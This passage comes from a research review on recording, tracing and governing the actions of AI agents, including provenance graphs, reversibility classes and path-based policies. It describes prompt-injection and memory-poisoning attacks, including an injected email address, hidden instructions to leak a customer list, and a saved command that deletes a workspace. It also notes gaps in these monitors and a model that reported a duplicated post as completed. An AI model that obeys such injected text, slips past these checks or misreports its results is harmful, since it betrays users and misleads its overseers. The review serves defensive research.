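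Neither system can follow an action onto a machine that it isn't running on. When the agent sends an email, the local kernel handles the connection to the mail server, but the server stores and forwards the message on another machine. Kernel events can also be too low-level to answer an overseer's question. They show a write to a database file, but may not show which customer's record changed.

### Naming actions by their effects

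An overseer usually wants to know whether the agent shared a confidential document or deleted a customer, and no system call corresponds to either. Mishra and Sharad's gateway goes some way towards this by translating each tool's operations into a few common verbs. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, use a fuller description, with four parts:

⟨action class, effects, parameter roles, context⟩

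Suppose a user asks an agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. The action class is sending an email, whichever tool the agent uses. The effects are the changes that sending the email causes. The parameter roles identify which argument is the recipient and which is the attachment. The context includes the plan the call belongs to, where the tool and each argument came from, and the facts SecureGARD has verified so far.

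SecureGARD then applies rules that connect actions with states of the world. An action can require a state, establish it, invalidate it or observe it. For each proposed action *x*, SecureGARD works out which requirements are missing:

missing(*x*) = required(*x*) \ verified

SecureGARD blocks any action that exceeds what the user's request allows. If the action is within those limits but something is missing, it has to wait. Otherwise it can go ahead. In the example, an injected email gives an attacker's address for Dora and claims that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD doesn't count the claim as evidence, so the call waits for a contact lookup. The lookup returns a different address, so SecureGARD blocks the call.

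After a successful action, SecureGARD updates its list of verified facts:

new facts = (old facts \ invalidated(*x*)) ∪ established(*x*) ∪ observed(*x*, *result*)

This list is closer to a record of effects than a tool-call log is, but some of its entries are better supported than others. An observed fact needs structured evidence in the tool's result. An established fact comes from rules that define the effects of a successful action of that kind. The list will be wrong if the tool falsely reports success or does something the rules don't include.

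Xiong and colleagues used three benchmarks to test SecureGARD as a defence against prompt injection. In the table, "attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded and "tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with SecureGARD.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini: attacks | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | Qwen3.8-Flash: attacks | Qwen3.8-Flash: tasks |
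| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% | 2.8% → 0% | 87.3% → 61.4% |
| ASB | 49.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 34.8% | 10.5% → 0% | 23.7% → 35.3% |
| AgentDyn | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% | 2.2% → 0% | 73.3% → 26.7% |

No attack succeeded, but the agents usually completed fewer tasks, and far fewer on AgentDyn. The rules came from AgentDojo training runs, so the other two benchmarks better test whether the rules work with new tools.

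It's less clear how much of the security comes from naming effects. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo, and in 421 of them SecureGARD altered at least one tool result before the model read it. The agent proposed an action that served the attack in only 38 runs. The rules rejected or delayed such actions in 13 runs, and such actions went ahead in 26, although none achieved the attacker's goal. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from cleaning the tool results. Removing the shared description of actions lowered completion of ordinary tasks by 34.1 percentage points, so the description's clearest benefit was helping the agent finish its work.

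SecureGARD depends on someone knowing what each tool does. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) find this out from the tool's code. Their example is `write_file`, whose description mentions only writing content to a file. The code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. A user who works on confidential software may not want that, but neither the description nor a tool-call log shows it.

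The analyser follows every possible path through the code without running it, and looks for known functions that write files, open connections and so on. It condenses the findings into a synopsis, which for `write_file` lists a file write that depends on the path and the content, and a network write that depends on the content. The network entry is accurate but coarse, since only the content's length leaves the machine.

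A synopsis describes what a tool can do, not what it did in a particular call. The analyser can't predict which path the agent will supply, so it has to assume that `write_file` could overwrite any file. To narrow this down, the tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or address against the user's policy during the call. The analyser confirms that every effect is wrapped and that the code can't alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

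Adam and colleagues compared this hybrid with three alternatives, using recorded sessions from three coding scenarios. Each scenario had an intended version and a harmful one, such as publishing a project whose settings file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
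| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases are enough to show that the idea works, but too few to show how often it would fail. Adam and colleagues also assumed that a correct policy was available for every call. Their prototype analyses tools written in Rust, and they expect more false rejections in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. The analyser cannot analyse shell commands, databases or web services.

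That last limit matters for `shell.run`, whose effects depend on the command the agent writes. For shell commands, the prototype makes all file changes temporary and checks them when the command ends. It also routes network traffic through a filter on internet domains. In the sales run, the filter would catch the upload if the policy didn't allow the outside server's domain. The overseer could also inspect the file changes, which the log didn't show, before they became permanent.

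### Which effects can someone undo?

Once an overseer finds a harmful action, they need to know whether anyone can reverse it. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that no existing operating system classifies operations as reversible, compensable or irreversible. They want platforms to do this and to require extra authorisation for irreversible operations.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define these classes formally. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ that exactly restores the previous state:

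exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here id means "no change". Creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action leads to an acceptable state. For example, a traveller who has bought a ticket may be able to cancel it for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data. Zhai and colleagues call a fourth class, actions that change nothing, idempotent. Reading a file is an example. Engineers more often use the word for actions that are safe to repeat.

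Researchers disagree about how to classify sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes it as irreversible, because the software that runs the agent cannot restore the previous state by itself. The right classification depends on what the email contained. A correction may fix a wrong sales total, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list to an outsider.

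*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes. It treats any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message.

| Class | What recovery involves | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact return to the previous state | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 |
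| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 |

A previous state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the person or agent responsible has the right to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log could meet the first condition but not the other two. Where an operator relies on a saved copy, Waghmare and Sufi require the harness to save it before the call and reference it in the audit record. This is probably the most direct way for a log to show a change to a file, since an overseer can compare the copy with what is there now.

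Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action works. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's, in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared three versions of the file kept the person's edit. If both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so an overseer who compared only those two states would not notice the lost row.

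The class labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and matched the original label in 75 cases. In 67 of the other 73, he chose a more severe class. The labels that tool makers supply under MCP cannot replace the class labels. They led to a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, and they cannot express compensation.

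Few agent systems can act on such labels. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that rollback is rare, especially for effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that marks the effects a rollback won't automatically repair, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

### When the reply goes missing

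Sometimes the overseer has no reply to start from. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, separate three facts that a success-or-failure field combines: whether the agent had permission for the action, whether the effect occurred, and whether the caller has acceptable evidence that it occurred.

Suppose an agent asks a supplier to make a payment and the request times out. The supplier may have done nothing, or it may have paid and then lost the connection before replying. The tool-call log is the same in both cases, even though the best next step is different.

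| Next step | Payments if the supplier did nothing | Payments if the supplier paid and the reply was lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 1 |
| Try another supplier | 1 | 2 |
| Retry with the same supplier, which recognises repeats | 1 | 1 |

The timeout alone gives no basis for choosing between the first two options. A supplier can recognise repeats if each request has an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same whenever the caller retries an action. If the supplier has already acted on that key, it doesn't act again.

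Waghmare and Sufi built software that sits between an agent and its suppliers and records such cases as "unknown" instead of "failed". After an unknown outcome, it won't switch to another supplier. They tested it with scripted requests and simulated suppliers, without a language model. In one set of tests, the supplier acted but its reply was lost, was malformed or lacked evidence. A policy of always retrying elsewhere reported success in all 50 variants of each fault, but caused the effect twice every time. The new software caused no duplicates at a second supplier, but it left these requests unresolved. It also completed none of the 50 requests in which the supplier had timed out before acting, where a retry would have been harmless.

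Caution about switching suppliers doesn't help if the original supplier can't recognise repeats, and a retry then caused a second effect in all 50 variants. In a separate test, Waghmare and Sufi crashed the software at different moments and restarted it. All 60 runs eventually reported success, but 25 of them had produced the effect twice. A log of final replies would have shown 60 successes, and the researchers found the duplicates only because they kept a separate ledger of what the suppliers did.

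These mechanisms are not new, and a simpler combination of standard parts did equally well on every fault. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a record should have an entry for "unknown", the key for the action and the name of the supplier that can later confirm the outcome.

The same problem occurs with real models. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout.

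In one run from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the model listed the account's recent posts before publishing an announcement again, as a careful person might. The first request took effect late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the model reported the task as completed. In another run, the same model attached an idempotency key to its original post, so it could safely retry without checking.

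Agents don't always use the key correctly. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key along with an irrelevant one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description of the other was "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes. It seems safer for the harness to manage the keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives a formula for this:

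*k* = hash(agent, action type, content, time period)

The harness should store the key and reuse it, because a key recalculated in the next time period will be different. If the outside service doesn't support keys, the harness can check whether the action has succeeded before retrying, but the original action can still take effect between the check and the retry.

A similar risk arises when an operator returns an agent to a state saved before it made a payment. The agent has no memory of the payment and may make it again. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a log of irreversible calls that survives the reset. If the agent repeats a call with the same meaning, the software returns the old reply without acting again. If the recipient or amount has changed, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

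### Effects beyond the recorder's reach

If the operator of the sales agent adopts all of these measures, the record will include the files that `report.py` opened, the upload, the class of each action and confirmation that the mail server accepted one message. It still won't include what the recipients do with the email, such as a manager ordering stock based on a wrong total.

A better recorder on the operator's own systems wouldn't capture these events, because they involve other people's devices and decisions. AgentLoupe's label stays in the sender's kernel memory and doesn't travel with the message. Code analysis covers the tool that sends the email but not what the reader does afterward. Querying the mail server might confirm delivery, but it wouldn't reveal a conversation in which someone repeats the figures. Even if the operator later learned of the stock order, it would have to ask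 the manager whether the email was the reason.

The operator also can't take the information back. Waghmare and Sufi note that limiting the data an agent sends to a supplier can't revoke what the supplier already has, or stop it from keeping the data and drawing conclusions from them. The operator can record exactly what was sent, to whom and when, so that someone knows whom to contact if the email turns out to be wrong or confidential.

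## Can a provenance graph show what led to an action?

An overseer who finds that the sales agent emailed an outsider needs to know where the address came from and why the agent used it. A tool-call log lists the steps in order but doesn't show which step supplied the address. A provenance graph adds edges that link each item to the data, actions and actors it came from.

### The W3C model

The usual starting point is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, which predates today's agents. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node:

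- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an email address.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a program does when it runs.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or software, so both the user and the AI agent qualify.

Edges point from the later item to the earlier one, so an overseer can follow them back in time. The table shows the main relations in the version of the sales run with the hidden instruction. The agent made four requests to the model, and the fourth produced the email.

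| Relation | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `used` | An activity began to use an entity | The fourth model request used the text of the supplier's page |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity finished producing an entity | The `web.fetch` call generated the page text |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | An entity is based on an earlier one | The recipient's address came from the page text |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had responsibility for an activity | The AI agent made the `mail.send` call |
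| `actedOnBehalfOf` | An agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The AI agent acted for the user |

In the harmless version of the run, the address came from the user's contacts. The page text was still in the input when the model wrote the email, so only the `wasDerivedFrom` edge in the graph would change, and it would lead to the contacts instead.

That edge is also the hardest to establish. W3C says a derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but that the chain alone isn't enough. Its example is an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while producing the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. W3C leaves others to decide when a derivation exists.

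The `actedOnBehalfOf` edge doesn't replace the delegation records described earlier. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where content came from. A tool can appear in both graphs. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, and the inbox may contain an attacker's instructions.

### Adding prompts and responses

W3C's core model has no specific types for a prompt, an AI model or a model's response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them for scientific workflows, in which an agent's decision may feed into simulations and other programs. It treats each request to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its settings, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the AI agent. Each tool run is another activity, linked to any model requests that informed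 it. The graph also includes ordinary computing tasks, so a user can trace a decision into the work that followed.

Programmers collect the data by adding a marker to each tool's code and wrapping the software that calls the model. Flowcept, an open-source system, then records the tool's inputs and outputs and the model's prompt and response.

One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of several control options, and another program scores them. The agent then asks GPT-4o to choose an option. Each choice becomes an input to the next decision, so an error can spread through a print with thousands of layers. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a user can trace it back to the prompt, response, scores and sensor readings, and then forward to the later layers.

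Souza and colleagues demonstrate five such searches on a workflow that imitates one still in development. They don't measure the overhead of recording or how often a search leads to the true cause of an error. Since every decision feeds into the next, the forward search returns all the later decisions, including any that the error didn't change.

### Agent-Sentry: where each argument came from

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use a smaller graph to detect prompt injection while an agent is running. They represent a run as

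τ = (*u*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)

where *u* is the user's prompt and each *c* is a tool call. These are the only nodes. If an argument of call *c*ᵢ came from the result of an earlier call *c*ⱼ, the graph has an edge from *c*ⱼ to *c*ᵢ, labelled with the argument's name. An edge from *u* means that the value came from the user's prompt. The edges therefore run forward in time, the opposite of W3C's.

Sequeira and colleagues separate action tools, which change something, from retrieval tools, which read data. They count a retrieval tool as untrusted if outsiders can write what it returns. For example, a tool that reads incoming email is untrusted, but one that reads the user's own drafts is trusted.

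The untrusted hop depth of an argument measures how many untrusted retrievals in a row fed into its value. If *s* is the set of the argument's sources, then

depth(*s*) = the largest *h*(*c*) among all sources *c* in *s*

where:

- *h*(*c*) = 0 if *c* is the user's prompt or a call to any tool other than an untrusted retrieval tool.
- *h*(*c*) = 1 + the largest depth among the arguments of *c* if *c* is a call to an untrusted retrieval tool.

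An argument without sources has a depth of 0.

In the sales run, the calls are *c*₁ (`files.read`), *c*₂ (`web.fetch`), *c*₃ (`shell.run`) and *c*₄ (`mail.send`). Suppose that the agent copied the recipient's address from the supplier's page and had found the page's URL in the sales file, which the operator trusts. The calculation starts with the URL:

depth(URL) = *h*(*c*₁) = 0

depth(recipient) = *h*(*c*₂) = 1 + depth(URL) = 1

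If the address had come from the user's contacts, the depth would be 0. If the agent had instead found the URL on another web page, whose own URL the user had supplied, the depth would be 2. Sequeira and colleagues describe a depth of 2 or more as the signature of a laundered injection, which passes through several untrusted sources before reaching an action. Ordinary research can also produce the same depth, for example when a user asks an agent to search the web for a supplier and write to the address on its site.

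The count also returns to zero whenever a value passes through a trusted tool. If an agent saved the address in the user's notes and read it back, the depth would be 0. Agent-Sentry has a separate check that searches the results of earlier untrusted retrievals for the same value. This would catch the address if the agent had fetched the page in the same run, but not if it had saved the address in an earlier run.

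### How Agent-Sentry learns the source

Agent-Sentry gets the edges from the model itself. It adds instructions to the model's input and extra fields to each tool's description, so the model has to list the sources of every argument and label the value as copied, derived or generated. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs.

An attacker who can influence the model's choice of action may also influence its account of the sources. Agent-Sentry therefore checks whether a value that the model claims to have copied from a trusted source occurs there. It also counts the arguments whose values appear word for word in earlier untrusted results. If the model names a source that doesn't exist in the run, Agent-Sentry labels it unknown and treats it as hostile. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks reduce but don't remove the dependence on the model's own reports.

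A classifier then sorts each action into allow, block or ambiguous. One version of the classifier is a machine-learning model that uses 17 features, including the untrusted hop depth, and the other combines 11 handwritten tests into rules. The system checks ambiguous actions against a list of argument values from earlier harmless runs. If an action is still ambiguous, a second language model compares it with the user's request.

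Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from seven agents. Their new benchmark, Agent-Sentry Bench, has 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks. A smaller set, built from the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, has 126 harmless runs and 544 successful attacks. In the table, "held out" means the researchers fitted the system to part of the set and tested it on the rest.

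| Test | Classifier | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Sentry Bench, held out | Learned | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench, held out | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Original tasks, fitted only to Agent-Sentry Bench | Learned | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Original tasks, fitted only to Agent-Sentry Bench | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Original tasks, held out | Learned | 69.1% | 91.2% |
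| Original tasks, held out | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Original tasks, fitted and tested on the same runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures, in the last row, are the least useful guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle new work, because the rules had already been fitted to the runs in the test. On new runs of the original tasks, the system still blocked at least 90% of attacks, but it also stopped between 13% and 36% of harmless runs.

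Much of this loss comes from how users phrase requests. The original tasks often ask the agent to read a bill and pay it, so the account number comes from a file that an outsider may have written. This looks like an injection in the graph. The new benchmark has more prompts in which the user supplies an important value directly.

How much of the protection comes from the graph is also unclear. With a carefully tuned prompt, the second language model alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs on Agent-Sentry Bench and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as well as the whole system. With an untuned prompt, it allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. The graph makes the system less dependent on that prompt and much faster, since only 3.1% of actions reach the second model when the learned classifier comes first. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds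 for the second model alone.

In one test, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells it to email a contact named Lily. Other tasks include legitimate messages to Lily, so a list of approved recipients would have to allow all emails to her or none. Agent-Sentry uses the graph to find that the address came from a tool result, but it relies on the second model to compare the call with the user's request. That model blocks the call because the user hadn't asked the agent to email anyone.

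### Agent-BOM: tracing an attack in both directions

Agent-Sentry's graph covers the calls in one run. It has no nodes for the agent's long-term memory or for add-ons that someone installed months earlier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, include these in a graph called Agent-BOM, which they designed for investigations after an incident. The name refers to a bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Formally, the graph is

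*B* = (*A*, *V*, *E*, α)

where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes, *E* the edges and α a function that attaches security information to them, such as whether a source is trusted or a user confirmed an action.

The nodes form two layers. The static layer contains components that exist before a run or persist between runs: models, standing prompts, tools, add-ons, code and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains outside input, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. Some edges connect the layers, for example when an action calls a tool or writes to memory, and others connect one agent to another.

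Each audit rule has four parts. Applied to the email in the sales run, the rule for tool misuse would work as follows:

1. The search starts at an entry point, here the call to `mail.send`.
2. Backward tracing follows the edges to the decision, its context and the supplier's page.
3. Forward tracing looks for the effect, here the mail server's acceptance of the message.
4. The rule reports a violation if the arguments are dangerous, untrusted content influenced them and the effect went beyond the user's task.

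Li and colleagues wrote ten rules, one for each risk in a list from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Software can follow the graph's edges, but some of the rules' conditions require judgement. For example, the auditor needs to know what the user wanted to decide whether an email went beyond the task.

Li and colleagues tested the rules with four attacks on OpenClaw, a platform whose agents can use local files, memory and email. In one, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent took it for a user preference and saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, it retrieved the command and carried it out. The backward search linked the deletion to the saved memory, and a second search linked the memory to the attacker's input. A list of calls from the later session would not have shown that input, because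 it came before the session began.

The other attacks involved a weather add-on that stole private files, an altered message between cooperating agents, and a malicious agent that persuaded another to send emails without confirmation. Agent-BOM reconstructed all four. These are useful demonstrations, but Li and colleagues chose the attacks to match the risks their rules cover. They don't report how often the rules miss an attack or flag harmless work, and they assume that an attacker can't alter the recording system.

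### Why data flow does not establish influence

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between a log, an execution graph and links from claims to evidence. A log lists events, and an execution graph adds what depended on what. Links from claims to evidence record what supports each claim. For example, a link could connect the total in the sales summary to the rows that add up to it. The hidden instruction may have caused the email without giving the agent any good reason to send it, so the graph needs separate edges for cause and support.

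The survey also grades edges by where they come from. Instrumented edges come from software during the run, inferred edges from a person or model afterwards, and declared edges, the weakest kind, from the agent's own reports. On this scale, Agent-Sentry's edges start as declared, although the system checks some of them.

An ordinary log can supply a provenance graph with instrumented edges for what a step used and produced, but it can't show that the step would have turned out differently without a particular item. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat this kind of dependence as something investigators always have to infer, however detailed the log is.

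In ordinary software, an investigator can often follow a value from one variable to the next. But a language model computes its output from its whole input at once, so any part of the input may have affected its choice of action. The harness can record everything that enters and leaves the model, but this record shows only that a given page was available, not whether it affected the choice.

Anyone who draws the graph therefore has to choose between two kinds of error. They can connect the email to every item in the model's input, including items that made no difference, or only to sources that share a value with its arguments, which leaves out text that influenced the decision in another way.

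The second error matters for security. The supplier's page could contain an instruction to attach the latest customer list and send it to the company's mailing list. The agent would find the file in the user's folder and the mailing list in the user's contacts. Both arguments would have an untrusted hop depth of 0, even though the page caused the disclosure. Sequeira and colleagues assume that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source, but this one has none.

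### Testing influence by replay

An investigator can test for influence by removing an item from the model's input and asking the model to choose again. The influence of an item *x* on an action *a* is then

P(*a* | whole input) − P(*a* | input without *x*)

To test the effect of the supplier's page, the investigator could repeat the fourth model request 20 times with the page and 20 times without it, stopping each run before the harness carries out the call. If the model chose the outside address 19 times with the page and never without it, the page almost certainly caused the difference.

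A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the same instruction also appeared in the agent's memory, removing only the page might change nothing, even though either copy was enough to cause the email. The investigator also needs the complete input and the same version of the model. Restarting the whole task isn't enough because the agent may take a different path, so Sequeira and colleagues ran their tests on recorded runs.

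Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend spending money on the ability to replay steps instead of on more detailed logs. They also found no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain. So there is still little evidence about how often these graphs lead an investigator to the right cause.

### Can the model's written reasoning fill the gap?

Many models write out their reasoning before they request a tool. If the sales agent wrote that the supplier's page contained a request for a copy of the report, an overseer would have a strong lead. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues count such text as a declared source, because the model produced it and it isn't an observation of the computation behind the choice. A model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. An overseer therefore can't rule out the page as a cause just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

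Reasoning that the harness saved before the action could have affected the call, because it was part of the input for what the model wrote next. An explanation requested afterwards could not have affected it, nor could an account that another model reconstructs from the log, as in the Watson system described earlier. A record should label these three kinds of text separately, since a field called "reasoning" could contain any of them.

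Even accurate reasoning can rest on a false premise. In the OpenClaw attack, the agent could correctly cite a preference in its memory as the reason for deleting the workspace, but it was mistaken about whose preference it was. An investigator could discover this by following the graph from the memory back to the attacker's input, so the agent's reasoning and the graph are more useful together than either is alone.

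### What a cautious graph can establish

A graph is better at ruling out influences than at proving them. Under W3C's definition, an entity can't affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. For instance, the agent read the sales file seven seconds before it fetched the supplier's page, so the page couldn't have caused that read. If the harness records the full input for each model request, an overseer can exclude anything that had not yet reached the model. This only works if the record includes indirect routes, such as a memory or file that an earlier run created from the same page.

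Matching values can also be strong evidence. If a long account number appears in one document and nowhere else in the model's input, the model almost certainly copied it from there. Matching is much less reliable for common words, short numbers and text that the model has paraphrased.

When the source is unclear, the operator can treat it as untrusted, as Agent-Sentry does. An operator could go further and treat every action as suspect once untrusted text has entered the model's input. This would flag the disclosure of the customer list, but also most of the work of an agent that reads email or browses the web. The kernel labels described earlier have a similar problem when they spread to every program that reads an edited settings file.

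The agent's design can make a missing edge more reliable evidence that there was no influence. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps from the user's request and a separate, isolated model handles untrusted content, so text on a web page has much less opportunity to change the plan. When Sequeira and colleagues tested CaMeL on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs. Runs took 26.6 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds for Agent-Sentry with the learned classifier.

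Caution also makes the graph larger. If each of *n* calls may depend on every earlier call, the graph needs

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

edges between calls. That is 6 edges for the sales run, 4,950 for a run with 100 calls and 499,500 for one with 1,000. A backward search from the last call would return the entire run, which gives an investigator little help in deciding where to look. Agent-Sentry avoids most of these edges by linking only the stated sources of each argument, but it then risks missing influences that leave no value behind.

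Storage can grow in the same way, because each model request usually repeats the earlier conversation. If every request adds 1,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the harness never shortens the conversation, saving the full input for 100 requests takes about 5 million tokens. Saving each new piece once, with a list of the pieces in each request, takes about 100,000 tokens plus the lists, and the investigator can still rebuild the exact input for a replay. Li and colleagues propose further savings, such as removing irrelevant paths between agents and auditing selectively, but leave them to future work.

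## Can rules apply to a sequence of actions instead of a single call?

Overseers mostly use a provenance graph to explain an action an agent has already taken. An operator can also check the history during a run, before each call goes ahead. This helps when a combination of steps causes the harm. For example, reading a customer database and emailing a supplier may each be part of an agent's job, but an agent that does both may be leaking the database.

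*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many violations arise from a sequence of steps and cannot be found by inspecting each step alone. It proposes rules about the execution path, the ordered steps an agent has taken so far in a task. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which develops a platform for enforcing such rules.

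### The policy function

Each completed step *s* on the path has a type τ, an input and an output. After *i* steps the path is *P*ᵢ = (*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ). The agent then proposes an action *s*\*, which has a type and an input but no output yet. A policy *j* is a function

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where:

- *A* is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- *P*ᵢ is the path so far.
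- *s*\* is the proposed action.
- Σ is the organisation's shared state, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. A policy engine, which sits between the agent and its tools, evaluates all the policies and combines the results into one score:

*v*ᵢ = 1 − ∏*ⱼ* (1 − π*ⱼ*(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, Σ))

Depending on the score, the engine lets the action through, pauses it to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or blocks it and ends the task. For most rules, it can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

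The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same score. An auditor with the stored inputs can reproduce a decision, even though the agent may behave differently on every run.

Kaptein and colleagues treat ordinary tool permissions as a special case of this function:

π_access = 0 if τ\* ∈ Allowed(*A*), and 1 otherwise

This formula uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. If an agent may read the database and send email, it may do both in any order and with any data.

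A prompt instruction such as "never email customer data" becomes part of the model's input and makes some paths less likely. It isn't a case of the function, because it doesn't produce a score or stop an action. If the model proposes such an email anyway, the prompt can't prevent the harness from sending it.

### The same email after different reads

One of the example policies scores a message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read:

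π = σ_max / σ_ceiling if *s*\* sends data outside the organisation, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the operator in the sales-report example labels files from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive) and treats `example.net` as an outside domain. The same `mail.send` call then gets three different scores.

| What the agent read before the email | Highest sensitivity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published price list | 0 | 0 |
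| `sales/q4.csv` | 2 | 0.5 |
| `sales/q4.csv` and a table of employees' pay | 4 | 1 |

The operator could set the engine to allow the first email, refer the second to a person and block the third. A permission for `mail.send` would produce the same result for all three.

The rule is crude because it doesn't check what the email contains. Even a thank-you note sent after the agent had read the pay table would score 1. The rule also doesn't distinguish the harmless sales run from the one with the hidden instruction, because it doesn't check where the recipient's address came from.

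### An information barrier between two agents

Banks separate the staff who advise on deals from the staff who trade, so that nobody trades on confidential knowledge of a deal. In Kaptein and colleagues' example, each side has its own agent. The advisory agent reads data it is permitted to see about a pending deal. It then delegates a question to the trading agent, which answers from data it is permitted to use. The advisory agent now has information from both sides, although neither agent broke a rule.

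The engine could prevent this by recording in Σ, when the advisory agent reads the deal data, that this agent has information from the advisory side. When the agent proposes the delegation, the engine checks that record and returns a score of 1 because the trading agent is on the other side. It can then block the request before it reaches the trading agent.

The advisory agent's path contains both the read and the proposed delegation, so the only other information the engine needs to evaluate this policy is which side the trading agent is on. Kaptein and colleagues' claim that nobody can evaluate the policy from one agent's path alone is therefore only partly true in this example.

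Shared state matters more when agents communicate through an intermediary. Suppose the advisory agent sends deal data to a scheduling agent, which then contacts the trading agent. The scheduling agent's path doesn't include reading a deal file, so the engine has to pass the barrier tag along with the message. Kaptein and colleagues recommend doing this for results that a sub-agent returns to the agent that called it, but leave open what else should be passed on.

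### PCAS: rules over a dependency graph

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built and tested PCAS, a system that enforces rules of this kind (*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, 2026). It takes an existing agent and a set of rules and adds the code for recording and checking. A later version of the paper renames the system FORGE.

PCAS keeps a dependency graph that covers all the agents in a system. An action depends on the messages in the agent's conversation, which depend on earlier tool results, and so on. Before each action, PCAS traces these dependencies backwards and tests the rules against everything it finds.

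Operators write the rules in a language derived from Datalog, a logic language. A simplified rule for the sales run might look like this:

```
Denied(a) :- SendsOutside(a),
             DependsOn(a, x), Untrusted(x),
             DependsOn(a, y), Confidential(y).
```

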